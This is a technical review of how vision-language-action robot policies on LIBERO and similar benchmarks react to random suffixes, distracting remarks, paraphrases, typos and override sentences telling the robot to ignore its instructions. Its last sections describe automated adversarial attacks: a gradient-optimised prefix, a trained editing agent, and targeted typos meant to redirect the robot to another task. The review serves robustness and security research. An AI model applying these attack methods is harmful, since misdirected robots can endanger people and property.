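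OpenVLA-OFT uses the same Llama 2 tokenizer as OpenVLA, so both networks receive the same tokens for a given instruction. OpenVLA-OFT lost 3.5 points, barely more than the sampling error. π0 uses a different tokenizer and lost 51 points, about as much as OpenVLA. If the way the tokenizer splits the string were the main problem, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT should have lost similar amounts.

An English sentence telling OpenVLA-OFT to disregard its instructions cut its success from 96.5% to 1.75%, so the policy was not simply ignoring its instructions. The random string was nearly harmless to this policy, whereas OpenVLA and π0 did worse with the random string than with the English sentence. The comparison is imperfect because, in the examples, the random string comes before the prompt's closing question mark and the English sentence comes after it.

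The string's position also mattered. The same sample string appears before the command in one condition and after it in another, and it splits into practically the same tokens in both places. OpenVLA lost 16 points when the string came first and 44.5 when it came last. The larger loss came from the position that leaves the command's own encoding intact. Yan and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits this result better, which is that the policy relies on the last tokens it reads when it chooses an action. However, an appended string is usually not quite last. In the LIBERO format that *VLA-Adapter* (2025) documents, the program puts the command into a fixed question, "What action should the robot take to …?", and adds a line break and a cue for the answer. The code also converts the instruction to lower case, so capitals in a random string would never reach the model.

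Stray symbols test the effect of splitting most directly because they break up the command's own words, as in "bas///ket". OpenVLA lost only 13 points with them, less than a third of what it lost when a random string followed the intact command. It lost 26 points with look-alike letters, which also break words into unfamiliar pieces. π0 showed the opposite pattern, losing 36 points with stray symbols but only 3 with look-alikes. Broken words can clearly do harm, but the amount varies too much between policies for the tokenizer alone to explain it.

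Length explains little of this. Xie and colleagues also repeated the whole question, which doubles the text using only familiar words, and OpenVLA's success fell by 8 points. Repetition reinforces the right command, so it isn't a perfect control. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) appended twenty filler words to commands for OpenVLA-OFT, and the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 rollouts, the same as without them. However, a harmless English reason of 12 to 14 words made it fail. Their prompts stayed well under the model's length limit, and the tokens converted back to the original text without error, so the tokenizer had lost nothing. Neither VLA-Fool nor *STRONG-VLA* tests OpenVLA with a suffix of meaningless but familiar words that has as many tokens as the random string, so length may still have some effect on that model.

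Xie and colleagues retrained OpenVLA on corrupted commands, including some with random suffixes, and then on clean ones. They adjusted only the weights inside the transformer's layers and left the tokenizer and embedding table unchanged, so a given suffix still produced the same tokens and starting vectors. Success with the random suffix nevertheless rose from 25.75% to 65.25%, close to the retrained policy's 69.25% on clean commands.

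OpenVLA-OFT tolerated gibberish in simulation but not on a physical robot. On an AIRBOT Play arm, a version of the policy put a cube on a plate in 8 of 10 attempts and a carrot in a bowl in 10 of 10. With a random suffix added to the command, it succeeded once with the cube and never with the carrot. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but a drop from 18 successes to 1 is far larger than chance would explain. The tokenizer was the same as in simulation, but the robot, the camera images and the fine-tuning data were different.

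## Irrelevant sentences around the command

A harmless remark in plain English can reduce a policy's performance about as much as a random string does. Moskalenko and colleagues added such remarks to correct commands, varying their length and how closely they resembled an instruction to a robot. None of the remarks contained a request the robot could carry out, so ideally they would have made no difference.

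The experiments covered OpenVLA, π0 and UniAct on all four LIBERO suites, and MoDE on only the Long suite. UniAct is a small policy built on a language model with half a billion parameters. LLARP was tested in Habitat 2.0, a simulator where the robot must navigate to objects as well as handle them. It uses the same language model as OpenVLA, Llama 2, but learned from more varied commands, some of them phrased as questions. Each LIBERO success rate comes from three random seeds with 50 rollouts each, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points.

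GPT-4.1 wrote the remarks and human experts checked them. On LIBERO the remarks had no capitals or punctuation, to match the training instructions. The table gives success rates averaged over remarks placed before and after the command. The exception is LLARP, whose figures match the appendix results for remarks placed before the command. The word counts are averages over the ten LIBERO examples of each type in the paper's appendix.

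| Added text | Example | Words | OpenVLA, Goal | UniAct, Goal | π0, Goal | MoDE, Long | LLARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| Single word | "moreover" | 1 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| Short remark | "nostalgia strikes after dinner" | 4.0 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 77.9 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Object description | "clamp is useful for woodworking" | 4.8 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 68.8 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
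| Infeasible command | "bite into a crisp apple" | 5.4 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 59.6 | 85.0 | 57.8 |
| Object location | "the mug is in the microwave" | 6.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 84.3 | 46.2 |
| Long remark | "he felt nostalgic holding his childhood toy once again" | 9.4 | 18.9 | 28.5 | 44.8 | 80.3 | 60.7 |

Adding a single introductory word to the command lowered OpenVLA's success rate on Goal by ten points, and adding a long remark lowered it by 59 points, or three-quarters of its clean success rate. The single word did not affect π0, but the long remark halved its success rate.

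Long remarks lowered MoDE's score on the Long suite by 15 points, compared with 21 for OpenVLA, 24 for π0 and 25 for UniAct. MoDE's main network receives the whole instruction as a single vector, so some of this drop can occur without extra tokens in the policy's input.

Moskalenko and colleagues report in their abstract that the drop from random text is within 10%, while the drop from command-like text of the same length is around 50%. These figures fit LLARP, which fell from 98.3% to 90.8% with a short remark and to 46.2% with an object location. They don't fit OpenVLA, which lost 34 points to short remarks on Goal and 13 to 19 on the other suites, or UniAct, which lost at least 17 points on every suite. The loss from a short remark stayed within ten points in only five of the 14 combinations of policy and test: MoDE, LLARP, and π0 on the three suites other than Goal.

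### Length and resemblance

The paper describes both short remarks and object locations as three to five words long, but in its LIBERO examples every short remark has four words and every object location has six or seven. The table sorts its rows by word count, and from the short remark down, the success rates of OpenVLA, π0 and MoDE fall with each row. Length alone could explain this, so these three models' results are weak evidence that resemblance to a command matters.

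The other two columns provide better evidence for resemblance. UniAct succeeded in 16% of rollouts with an object location and 28.5% with a long remark, even though the long remark has more words. For LLARP, the rates were 46.2% and 60.7%.

One LLARP rollout suggests that mentioning an irrelevant location can mislead a robot. The command was to find a lid and move it to the black table, and the added text mentioned an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, then wandered around the scene picking up a box, a piece of Lego and a strawberry, among other things. But added text can also mislead a policy without naming a competing place or object. On LIBERO, a Goal command came with a remark about a mug in a microwave, although no Goal task involves either. When the command was to turn on the stove and the added text was a long remark unrelated to the scene, π0 picked up a cup.

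Moskalenko and colleagues observed that without added text, OpenVLA and π0 usually reached for the right object and failed later, while moving or placing it. With added text, the arm sometimes went for the wrong object from the start. They describe these behaviours from videos and give no counts.

Long remarks reduced success most on Goal, where OpenVLA lost 76% of its clean success (36% to 41% on the other suites) and π0 lost 51% (13% to 27% on the others). One likely reason is that a policy cannot infer the task from the Goal scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that a single OpenVLA-OFT policy given unreadable instructions completed 100% of Object rollouts but only 10% of Goal rollouts.

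Goal also has the shortest commands, averaging about seven words, compared with 11 for Object and 15 for Spatial. A nine-word remark therefore makes up more than half of a typical Goal instruction. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this larger share from the effect of the policy's greater dependence on the instruction on Goal.

Even so, the command had some influence. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole command with an unrelated sentence, and π0.5 succeeded in 11.7% of Goal rollouts. Its predecessor π0 succeeded in 44.8% with the command and a long remark together, which suggests that the policy still used much of the command. OpenVLA's 18.9% is much closer to what a policy might achieve with no usable instruction.

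### Before or after the command

OpenVLA did worse when the added text came after the command than when it came before it. This was true in 22 of 24 comparisons (six types of text on four suites), and the average gap was six points. The largest gap was on Spatial, where success was 73.7% with an object description before the command and 50% with one after it. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, random strings also tended to reduce success more when they came after the command.

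For π0, position mattered only on Goal, where text after the command reduced performance by ten points more on average. On the other three suites, the average difference was less than one point.

LLARP uses the same language model as OpenVLA, but putting the added text after the command isn't always worse for it. When the text gave an object's location, LLARP's success rate was 46.2% with the text before the command and 58.9% with it after. When the text described an object, success fell from 89.8% before the command to 75.9% after. The effect of position seems to depend on what the added text says and how the policy was trained, so a result for one placement may not hold for another.

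### The similarity analysis

Moskalenko and colleagues propose that text does more harm when the language model represents it similarly to a command. To test this, they passed the remarks and the LIBERO commands separately through Llama 2 and took vectors from its final layers. One version of the analysis used each text's last-token vector, and the other used the average of all its token vectors. For each suite, they then compared the policies' success with the cosine similarity between each type of remark and the commands.

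In both versions, success fell as the remark became more similar to the command. Above a similarity of 0.75, the number of successful episodes fell by 20% to 50% depending on the suite, and by about 40% on average. They attribute this to the extra attention that a command-like remark receives, which shifts the final representation away from the one the action decoder learned to use. They also report that attention to the target object's name decreases as the remark becomes longer and more similar to the command.

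The correlation does not prove this explanation. The vectors come from the language model alone, without a camera image, and each text was encoded separately. The scores therefore cannot capture how a remark changes the encoding of a command when both appear in the same prompt, or what the policy does with the result. Robot training also changes how OpenVLA uses its language model.

Length is another possible cause. Each suite has only six types of added text, and they differ in length as well as in similarity to a command. A single word such as "moreover" is unlike a full command and does little harm, while longer texts have more room to resemble a command and to disrupt the policy. Even if similarity ranked the six types perfectly by harm, the ranking could therefore reflect length.

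Moskalenko and colleagues published the same success rates in an October 2025 preprint and added the similarity scores in the March 2026 version, so the scores fit results that were already known and were not used to predict new ones. Stronger evidence would come from testing remarks with the same number of tokens but different similarity scores, in the same position and with the same policy.

### Strange tokens and familiar ones

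Yan and colleagues attributed the damage from their code-like suffix to its unusual tokens. The remarks in Moskalenko and colleagues' experiment consisted almost entirely of common words, and OpenVLA still failed most of the time on Goal, so unusual tokens are not necessary for a large drop in performance. The experiment included no random strings, so it cannot show whether unusual tokens make the drop larger.

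A rough comparison with Xie and colleagues' random strings gives a mixed answer. The losses for long remarks are averages over the four suites.

| Points of success lost | OpenVLA, text before | OpenVLA, text after | π0, text before | π0, text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long English remark | 35 | 37 | 24 | 26 |
| Random string | 16 | 44.5 | 35 | 51 |

Random strings harmed π0 more than ordinary sentences did, both before and after the command. For OpenVLA, the ordinary sentence did about twice as much harm as the random string when placed before the command, and somewhat less harm than the random string when placed after it. The two experiments had different clean success rates, and the random strings probably had more tokens, so length could partly explain π0's larger losses with random strings.

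Length may also help explain why the similarity analyses by Yan and colleagues and by Moskalenko and colleagues gave opposite results. A longer insertion can lower the similarity of the whole instruction while making the added part more like a sentence in structure. Neither study varied similarity while holding length constant.

*LIBERO-MOR* tested added clauses and typos on the same seven policies, so the effects of familiar and broken words can be compared more evenly. One test added one, two or three distracting clauses to the original command, and another corrupted characters at random. The table shows the middle level of each change, which for typos was a 10% chance of corrupting each character. Each rate is based on 200 rollouts. The lighting column gives a reference for losses unrelated to text.

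| Success, % | Clean | Changed lighting | Two added clauses | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 67 | 0.5 | 61 |
| AVA-VLA | 95 | 63 | 1.5 | 59.5 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 75 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 56 |
| CogACT | 94 | 64 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 68 | 64 | 44 |
| UniVLA | 79 | 52.5 | 52 | 37.5 |

Even the mildest lighting change left π0.5 at 74%, so most of its apparent loss from added clauses may have little to do with language. For the five policies in the lower rows, two added clauses did at most seven points more harm than the lighting change. Typos did 4 to 20 points more harm than the clauses in all five, as one would expect if broken words were the greater problem.

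OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA showed the opposite pattern. A single added clause reduced their success rates almost to zero, while typos left them at about 60%. Length is unlikely to explain the drop for OpenVLA-OFT, since Karne and Balaji found that twenty filler words had no effect on that model. The content of the clauses probably matters more, but *LIBERO-MOR* scores only the original task, so its results do not show whether the robot tried to follow the added clause.

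More clauses did not always do more harm. π0.5 succeeded in 69%, 68.5% and 71% of rollouts with one, two and three clauses, differences small enough to be due to chance. UniVLA fell from 55.5% to 47.5% and TBD-VLA from 67% to 60.5%. The benchmark counts clauses, not tokens, so these results don't show how much success drops per added token.

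## How much success depends on the instruction and its wording

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in simulation fell by only 3.5 points when Xie and colleagues put a random string after its commands. The policy may have ignored the string and followed the command, or it may have recognised the task from the camera image and made little use of the text. Both would produce the same success rate. To distinguish them, researchers remove the correct instruction and measure how often the robot still completes the task.

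### Taking the instruction away

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote LIBERO's instructions in richer and more complex language for their benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus*. The success rates of ten policies, several of them variants of OpenVLA-OFT and π0, fell by 25.3 points on average. Only new backgrounds did less harm among the benchmark's seven kinds of change, which also include new camera angles, lighting and starting positions. When the researchers gave the policies an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with an instruction, and they concluded that it had in practice become a vision-action model that disregards language.

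The results don't fully support that conclusion. All ten policies lost at least 14 points when the instructions were rewritten, and the original OpenVLA lost 50, whereas a policy that completely ignored its text would have lost nothing. Fei and colleagues also write that the empty instruction caused a significant loss only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, in which OpenVLA-OFT scored 10% on Goal with unreadable instructions.

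Their best evidence that the robot neglects language comes from a different test, in which they changed both the instruction and the success condition. For example, the robot had to fetch the tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx" or random letters, and the robot still did the task just as it had with the real command. They show this for a single task and give no success rate. The task also comes from the Object suite, where a policy can recognise the task from the picture.

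*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of changing the instruction, using 28 tasks for one or two robot arms in another simulator. The researchers trained π0.5 and a smaller policy, ACT (Action Chunking Transformers), on the same demonstrations and ran 200 episodes for each task and condition. The table shows the relative change in success for π0.5 with two arms.

| Instruction | Change in success, % |
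|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the correct one | −63.6 |
| None | −72.2 |
| Another task's instruction | −87.8 |
| Random English words | −91.2 |

This policy completed only 12.6% of its tasks with the correct instruction, so the largest loss in the table is about 11 percentage points. The order of the rows is still informative. Random words lowered success more than no words did, even though they were ordinary English that a tokenizer splits in the usual way.

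The four changes had little effect on ACT. It receives the instruction as a single vector from a frozen CLIP encoder, and a paraphrase changed its average success by less than 1%. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT does not use the vector. ACT was still the more successful policy, completing 44.5% of the two-armed tasks with the correct instruction. It would also rank first for stability under changed text, probably because it did not use the text.

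### Measuring instruction reliance

A robot given an empty or random instruction may fail because the input is unlike anything in the policy's training data, rather than because information is missing. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each task's instruction with the training instruction for another task in the same suite. They kept the scene, starting position and success condition the same, so the robot could succeed only by doing something other than what the instruction said.

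The share of success that disappears in this test is the policy's *instruction reliance*:

reliance = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.8% of rollouts with the correct instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one. Its reliance is (96.8 − 74.4) / 96.8, or 23%. The original OpenVLA fell from 85.6% to 2.4% on the same suite, a reliance of 97%.

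Li and colleagues also measured how much success changed when they replaced the training instruction with a paraphrase for the whole rollout. The table shows both results for three policies.

| Suite | OpenVLA: reliance | Paraphrase, points | OpenVLA-OFT: reliance | Paraphrase, points | π0.5: reliance | Paraphrase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97% | −38.0 | 23% | −1.0 | 27% | −1.2 |
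| Object | 99% | −15.6 | 2% | −1.6 | 67% | +1.0 |
| Goal | 100% | −36.8 | 100% | −10.4 | 100% | −7.2 |
| Long | 100% | −19.0 | 8% | −3.0 | 39% | −4.0 |

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT put the scene's usual target in the basket in 96.4% of rollouts when the instruction named a different item. In four of the ten tasks, the named item wasn't in the scene, but leaving those tasks out barely changed the result. The Long figures are harder to interpret because none of the wrong instructions could be carried out in the scene the robot faced. They show only whether the robot falls back on the scene's usual task when given an impossible instruction.

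All three policies scored zero on Goal, which is worse than guessing. With Jiang and colleagues' unrelated sentence, π0.5 scored 11.7% there, about what a random choice among ten tasks would give. A score of zero suggests that the robots carried out the wrong instruction. Li and colleagues treat reliance as an upper bound because a wrong instruction can misdirect the robot in this way as well as withhold the right information.

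These results reconcile the claims that VLAs ignore language and that they collapse when the instruction changes. The first is nearly true of OpenVLA-OFT on Object but false of the same model design on Goal. The second fits the original OpenVLA, which depends on the instruction for nearly all its success in every suite.

Some reported collapses came from changing the scene or task, not the wording. Li and colleagues say *LIBERO-PRO* reports collapse under minimal rewording, but the 0% success rates in its tables come from tests that changed the scene, such as by moving objects, or the task, such as by asking for a bowl instead of a bottle. Paraphrases lowered the suite averages by two percentage points or less in every case except π0 on the Object suite. There the printed average drops from 98% to 90%, but the ten task results in that column average 97%, so the 90% is probably a misprint.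 In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues also list a policy called OpenVLA that paraphrases did not affect on the Goal suite. Its success rates without any changes to the tests, 93% to 99%, match those of OpenVLA-OFT and are far above the original OpenVLA's, so they probably tested the newer model.

### What reliance can and cannot predict

When a policy relies little on the instruction, a paraphrase can't reduce its success much, provided that the paraphrase is no more confusing than another task's instruction. Under that condition, OpenVLA-OFT could lose at most 1.6 points on Object (98.0 − 96.4). High reliance does not guarantee a large loss, since π0.5 depended on the instruction for two-thirds of its success on Object and lost nothing to rewording. On Goal, where reliance was 100% for every policy, a paraphrase removed 48% of the original OpenVLA's success but only 10% of OpenVLA-OFT's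 and 7% of π0.5's.

The limit does not hold for inserted text. OpenVLA-OFT's success averaged 64% over the four suites when it was given the wrong instruction. In Xie and colleagues' rollouts, it succeeded only 1.75% of the time when the correct instruction was followed by an English order to ignore it. The two experiments used different checkpoints and rollouts, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain much of it. The added sentence must have disrupted behaviour that the policy could produce even with the wrong instruction, so text can make a policy fail even if the policy makes little use of it.

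The same reasoning helps to explain why random strings lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only slightly. If Xie and colleagues spread their rollouts evenly over the four suites and the whole 3.5-point loss fell on Goal, success there would have dropped by 14 points. It would have dropped by about 90 points if the model had ignored the text, so OpenVLA-OFT must have recovered most of the commands despite the noise.

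A policy can rely heavily on the instruction without understanding it. On LIBERO-Goal, a policy chooses among ten tasks it has practised, so it only needs to tell ten sentences apart. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to existing LIBERO scenes, such as putting a bowl on the stove instead of the plate. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When only the destination changed, it failed in all 260 rollouts. Some of these failures may reflect difficulty with the movements, since the policy had never practised the new combinations. But Hou and Zhao attribute much of the problem to the design of LIBERO, which usually assigns one task to each layout and so lets a policy learn a fixed response to each image.

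### What different wording costs

Li and colleagues made most of their detailed measurements with the original OpenVLA on Spatial. They had a language model write the paraphrases, telling it to keep every object, attribute, spatial relation and goal. Each row in the table comes from 250 rollouts.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Success, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6 | |
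| Word substitution | "retrieve" for "pick up" | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| Conversational phrasing | "could you do that" at the end | 57.6 | 28.0 |
| Typos and casing | "ramekn" for "ramekin" | 56.8 | 28.8 |
| Free paraphrase | a mixture of new words and new structure | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| Restructuring | "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate" | 37.6 | 48.0 |

Restructured sentences did more than three times as much harm as substituted words. They also did much more harm than typos, even though they use common, correctly spelled words. If broken words were the main cause of failure, typos should have done the most harm. The figure for typos is probably too high, because some of the commands with typos were also reworded. For example, the one with "ramekn" begins "what i want is", which is not in the original.

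Results differed widely between tasks. With a free paraphrase, success fell from 100% to 32% on one Spatial task and rose from 84% to 92% on another. Because the average covers only ten tasks, these differences make the 38-point loss uncertain. When Li and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks, its 95% interval ran from about 22 to 53 points.

A paraphrase can also change the task by accident, and then the robot might be right to do something else. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases without knowing their type and judged that 78 changed the task. Leaving those out barely changed the losses, which were 48.8 points for restructuring and 28.6 for typos. Only one person judged the paraphrases, but the result makes it unlikely that accidental changes to the task explain the losses.

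The drop in OpenVLA's success depended partly on how closely a paraphrase resembled the training instruction. Pooled over all suites, the correlation between similarity and success was 0.36 when similarity was measured by shared three-letter sequences and 0.47 when it was measured by sentence embeddings. The drop did not correlate with the researcher's judgement of whether the paraphrase meant the same thing as the original. Some of the correlation with similarity reflects differences between types of paraphrase, and it was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5.

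### Names of objects

The only clear losses for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 were on the Goal suite, at 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. Results were much worse in *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger test that ran seven policies on 4,092 generated paraphrases of the ten Goal instructions, with the scenes unchanged.

| Policy | Original instructions, % | Paraphrases, % | Points lost |
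|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tuned on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tuned on Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 |
| π0.5, only the action expert tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 |

The two experiments largely agree on paraphrases that keep the names of objects. Li and colleagues kept every object reference in their paraphrases, and the OpenVLA-OFT policy tuned on Goal succeeded in 89.6% of rollouts. Kim, Kim and colleagues changed "stove" to "range" or "cooktop" in many of their instructions. In their experiment, the same model succeeded in 90.0% of rollouts when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 41.7% when it did not.

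A tokenizer would normally keep a common word like "range" whole, so splitting cannot explain why the policy fails with "range" but works with "stove". The policy has learned to act on one name for the object. A typo such as "staove" also removes that name, so it might do harm for the same reason a synonym does. One way to find out would be to compare typos in object names with typos in other words, which the typo experiments described so far don't do.

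Indirect requests lowered success further. Averaged over the seven policies, success was 82.7% when the paraphrase kept the wording of the action and about 48% when it turned the command into a question or a hint. The lowest average, 30.4%, came from hints that also renamed the object. Some indirect requests are hard even for a person to interpret. For example, "Is the stove heating up?" could be a request to turn the stove on or a literal question.

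In the benchmark used in Yin and Zhang's *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 instructions change only the action wording, 259 change only the object reference, and 2,963 change both. The headline losses therefore describe fairly heavy rewording. A user who changes only the action wording, for example by saying "switch on the stove", should expect fewer failures than the average implies.

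Kim, Kim and colleagues also examined how the robots failed. For each task, they averaged the paths of successful rollouts and used dynamic time warping, which can match paths travelled at different speeds, to measure how far each failed path lay from that average. They counted a failure as distant if its path lay farther from the average than that of any success. Depending on the policy, 80% to 96% of failures were distant, so the arm usually went somewhere else and only occasionally attempted the right task and failed. The measure cannot distinguish between an arm carrying out one of the other nine tasks and one carrying out no recognisable task.

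Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026) reports success rates between 51% and 82% on the same paraphrases. The best model, UnifoLM-VLA-0, scored 15.7 points below its average on clean tasks, although the benchmark labels that result provisional. The model with the highest overall score on *LIBERO-Plus*, which mostly changes the image or the scene, ranked only fourth on the paraphrases, so robustness to those changes is evidently a poor guide to robustness to rewording.

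### Narrow training language

Robot datasets contain very little variety of language for a policy to learn from. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audits several large collections and compares them with text used to train chatbots and with robot datasets that put more emphasis on language.

| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Share distinct | Different words |
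|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (kitchen robots) | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| BRIDGE (varied robot tasks) | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| ALFRED (household instructions) | 162,000 | 126,005 | 80% | 2,627 |
| Alpaca (chatbot training) | 53,000 | 52,996 | 99.8% | 18,141 |

Fewer than 1% of the commands in each dataset studied contained a negation. OpenVLA was trained to control robots on Open X-Embodiment, a collection that includes RT-1 and BRIDGE. Fine-tuning on a LIBERO suite then narrows the language further, to ten sentences.

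Paraphrasing the training instruction sharply lowered the probability that the original OpenVLA gave to correct actions. Li and colleagues measured the model's cross-entropy on the training demonstrations, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct action token. It was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase. Using p = e^(−loss), the typical probability fell from 99.98% to about 7%. The images and correct actions came from the same demonstrations, so the wording alone caused the drop. A random choice among 256 bins would give only 0.4%, so the paraphrase kept some of its influence.

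The audit does not test whether more varied language would help, but Li and colleagues found that further training on paraphrases removed nearly all of OpenVLA's drop in success on Spatial. The same amount of extra training on the original sentences left most of the drop in place. Adding more tasks with one sentence each did not have the same effect as adding paraphrases. The OpenVLA-OFT policy tuned on all four suites had seen four times as many tasks as the one tuned only on Goal, yet its success fell almost as much on the *LIBERO-Para* instructions.

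Narrow fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 also learned from one sentence per task and followed most of the rewordings that the original OpenVLA failed on. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera and joint readings that the original lacks, but these inputs don't show which of ten goals the user has in mind. Freezing π0.5's pretrained language model did not help either. When Kim, Kim and colleagues did this and tuned only the action expert, the policy did worse on the original instructions, and paraphrases halved its remaining success rate.

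## Small edits found by automated search

In the previous experiments, some paraphrases and typos left a policy's success unchanged and others ruined it, so a program that tries many versions of one command has a good chance of finding a bad one. Such a program solves an optimisation problem. With ℓ for the original command and ℓ′ for an edited one, it looks for

the ℓ′ with the greatest harm(ℓ′), subject to distance(ℓ, ℓ′) ≤ ε

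A program searches for a small edit to the instruction that causes harm, which can mean that the robot fails or that it completes a specific other task. The size of the edit is usually measured as edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and ε is the limit on it. The program also needs feedback, which may be gradients, the policy's actions, or only the outcome of a rollout. These choices can change an attack's reported success far more than the choice of robot policy does.

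### An early universal prefix

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked VIMA, an older policy whose prompts mix words and pictures. They searched for one 25-token prefix that would make VIMA fail whatever prompt followed it. With white-box access, they used gradients to choose the tokens, as Yan and colleagues later did with OpenVLA. VIMA computes a continuous action vector, then rounds it to one of a fixed set of arm positions. The search pushed that vector and features from the attention layers as far as possible from their values with the clean prompt.

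The search used one demonstration of one task, and the researchers then tested the prefix on 13 tasks. VIMA failed in 47.1% of rollouts with the optimised prefix and 20.8% with a random one. The 26-point difference better measures the search's effect than the 47.1% alone, because VIMA often failed some tasks even with a random prefix. On the Twist task, for example, it failed about 85% of the time with either prefix.

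Four tasks account for nine-tenths of the difference. On the task used for the search, VIMA failed in 0.7% of rollouts with a random prefix and 81.8% with the optimised one, so meaningless tokens did almost no harm there unless the program had selected them. Adding more random tokens had little effect, while lengthening the optimised prefix from 10 to 48 tokens raised the failure rate from 34% to 69%.

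The optimised prefix was a long run of word fragments that anyone reading the command would notice. Later researchers added limits meant to keep the edits inconspicuous.

### Edits written by a trained agent

Wu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to edit commands. Their system, SABER, gives this agent tools for changing characters, changing words and adding clauses. The agent can use the tools up to four times and change up to 200 characters, which is more than the length of a typical LIBERO command. For attacks meant to cause failure, its reward is

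R = F − λP

where F is 1 if the robot succeeds with the original command and fails with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. P is a penalty between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of tool uses and changed characters, and λ sets its weight.

The agent first imitated examples from a larger model, GPT-5 mini. It then trained by reinforcement learning, trying several edits of the same command and becoming more likely to produce the more successful ones. It had only black-box access to the robot policy throughout. Wu and colleagues trained other versions of the agent to prolong rollouts or to cause more collisions and similar violations.

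The agent trained only against π0.5, on the first seven tasks of each LIBERO suite. It was tested on the other three tasks of each suite, against π0.5 and five policies it had never attacked. The table shows averages over the six policies.

| Suite | Success with original command, % | Success with edited command, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6 | 86.7 | 8.9 |
| Object | 97.8 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
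| Goal | 100 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Long | 82.2 | 66.7 | 15.5 |
| Average | 93.9 | 73.3 | 20.6 |

Each policy had only 15 rollouts per suite, so one rollout is worth 6.7 percentage points. Across all six policies, the loss on Spatial is eight of 90 rollouts, which could be partly chance. The loss on Goal is 44 of 90, far too many for chance, although all of them come from the same three tasks.

Goal is also the suite where policies depend most on the instruction, so a large loss there is expected. DeepThinkVLA and InternVLA-M1, which the researchers chose for their explicit reasoning, lost the most on Goal, at 67 and 53 points. There were too few rollouts to show that reasoning made them more vulnerable, but it clearly did not protect them.

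Wu and colleagues do not report checking that an edited command still describes the same task. This matters most on Goal, where changing one word can turn the command into another that the robot has practised. A robot that correctly obeyed the new command would then be counted as failing. Replacing "stove" with "plate" takes four character edits, and the agent's failure attacks averaged 13.

The transfer to other policies fits this explanation, because a change of meaning would affect any policy that follows its instructions. π0.5, the policy used in training, lost 16.7 points over the four suites, and the other five lost between 15 and 26.7. An edit that exploited a peculiarity of π0.5's weights should have worked less well on the other policies.

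After training, the agent relied mainly on word edits, and character edits contributed little to its successful attacks. Wu and colleagues give no counts, but this is some evidence against the tokenizer explanation. Word edits mostly use ordinary tokens, so if broken words were the policies' main weakness, the agent should have learned to make typos instead. The evidence is limited because the cap on tool uses favoured edits that change more of the command at once.

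Training mainly made the agent's edits smaller. They averaged 76 changed characters across the three kinds of attack, compared with 169 for GPT-5 mini, which had the same tools but no special training. The trained agent's attacks were not much more harmful. They lowered π0.5's success by 16.7 points, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5 mini, a difference of about one rollout in 60.

### Sending the robot to a different goal

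Puthumanaillam and colleagues pursue a harder goal, which is to make the robot complete a different task that the attacker chose beforehand, using a command that still reads like the original. In their example, "put the bowl on the staove" makes the robot put the bowl on a plate.

They accept an edited command only if it meets four conditions:

- It is at most 12 character edits from the original.
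- It is readable, without junk words or invisible characters.
- It contains no word or synonym for the attacker's goal, and no phrase such as "ignore" or "instead".
- It keeps the original meaning. After spelling correction, a program must find the same action, object, relation and destination in it, and the original must be the closest match among the robot's known commands. A language model must also judge the task unchanged, with a confidence of at least 0.8.

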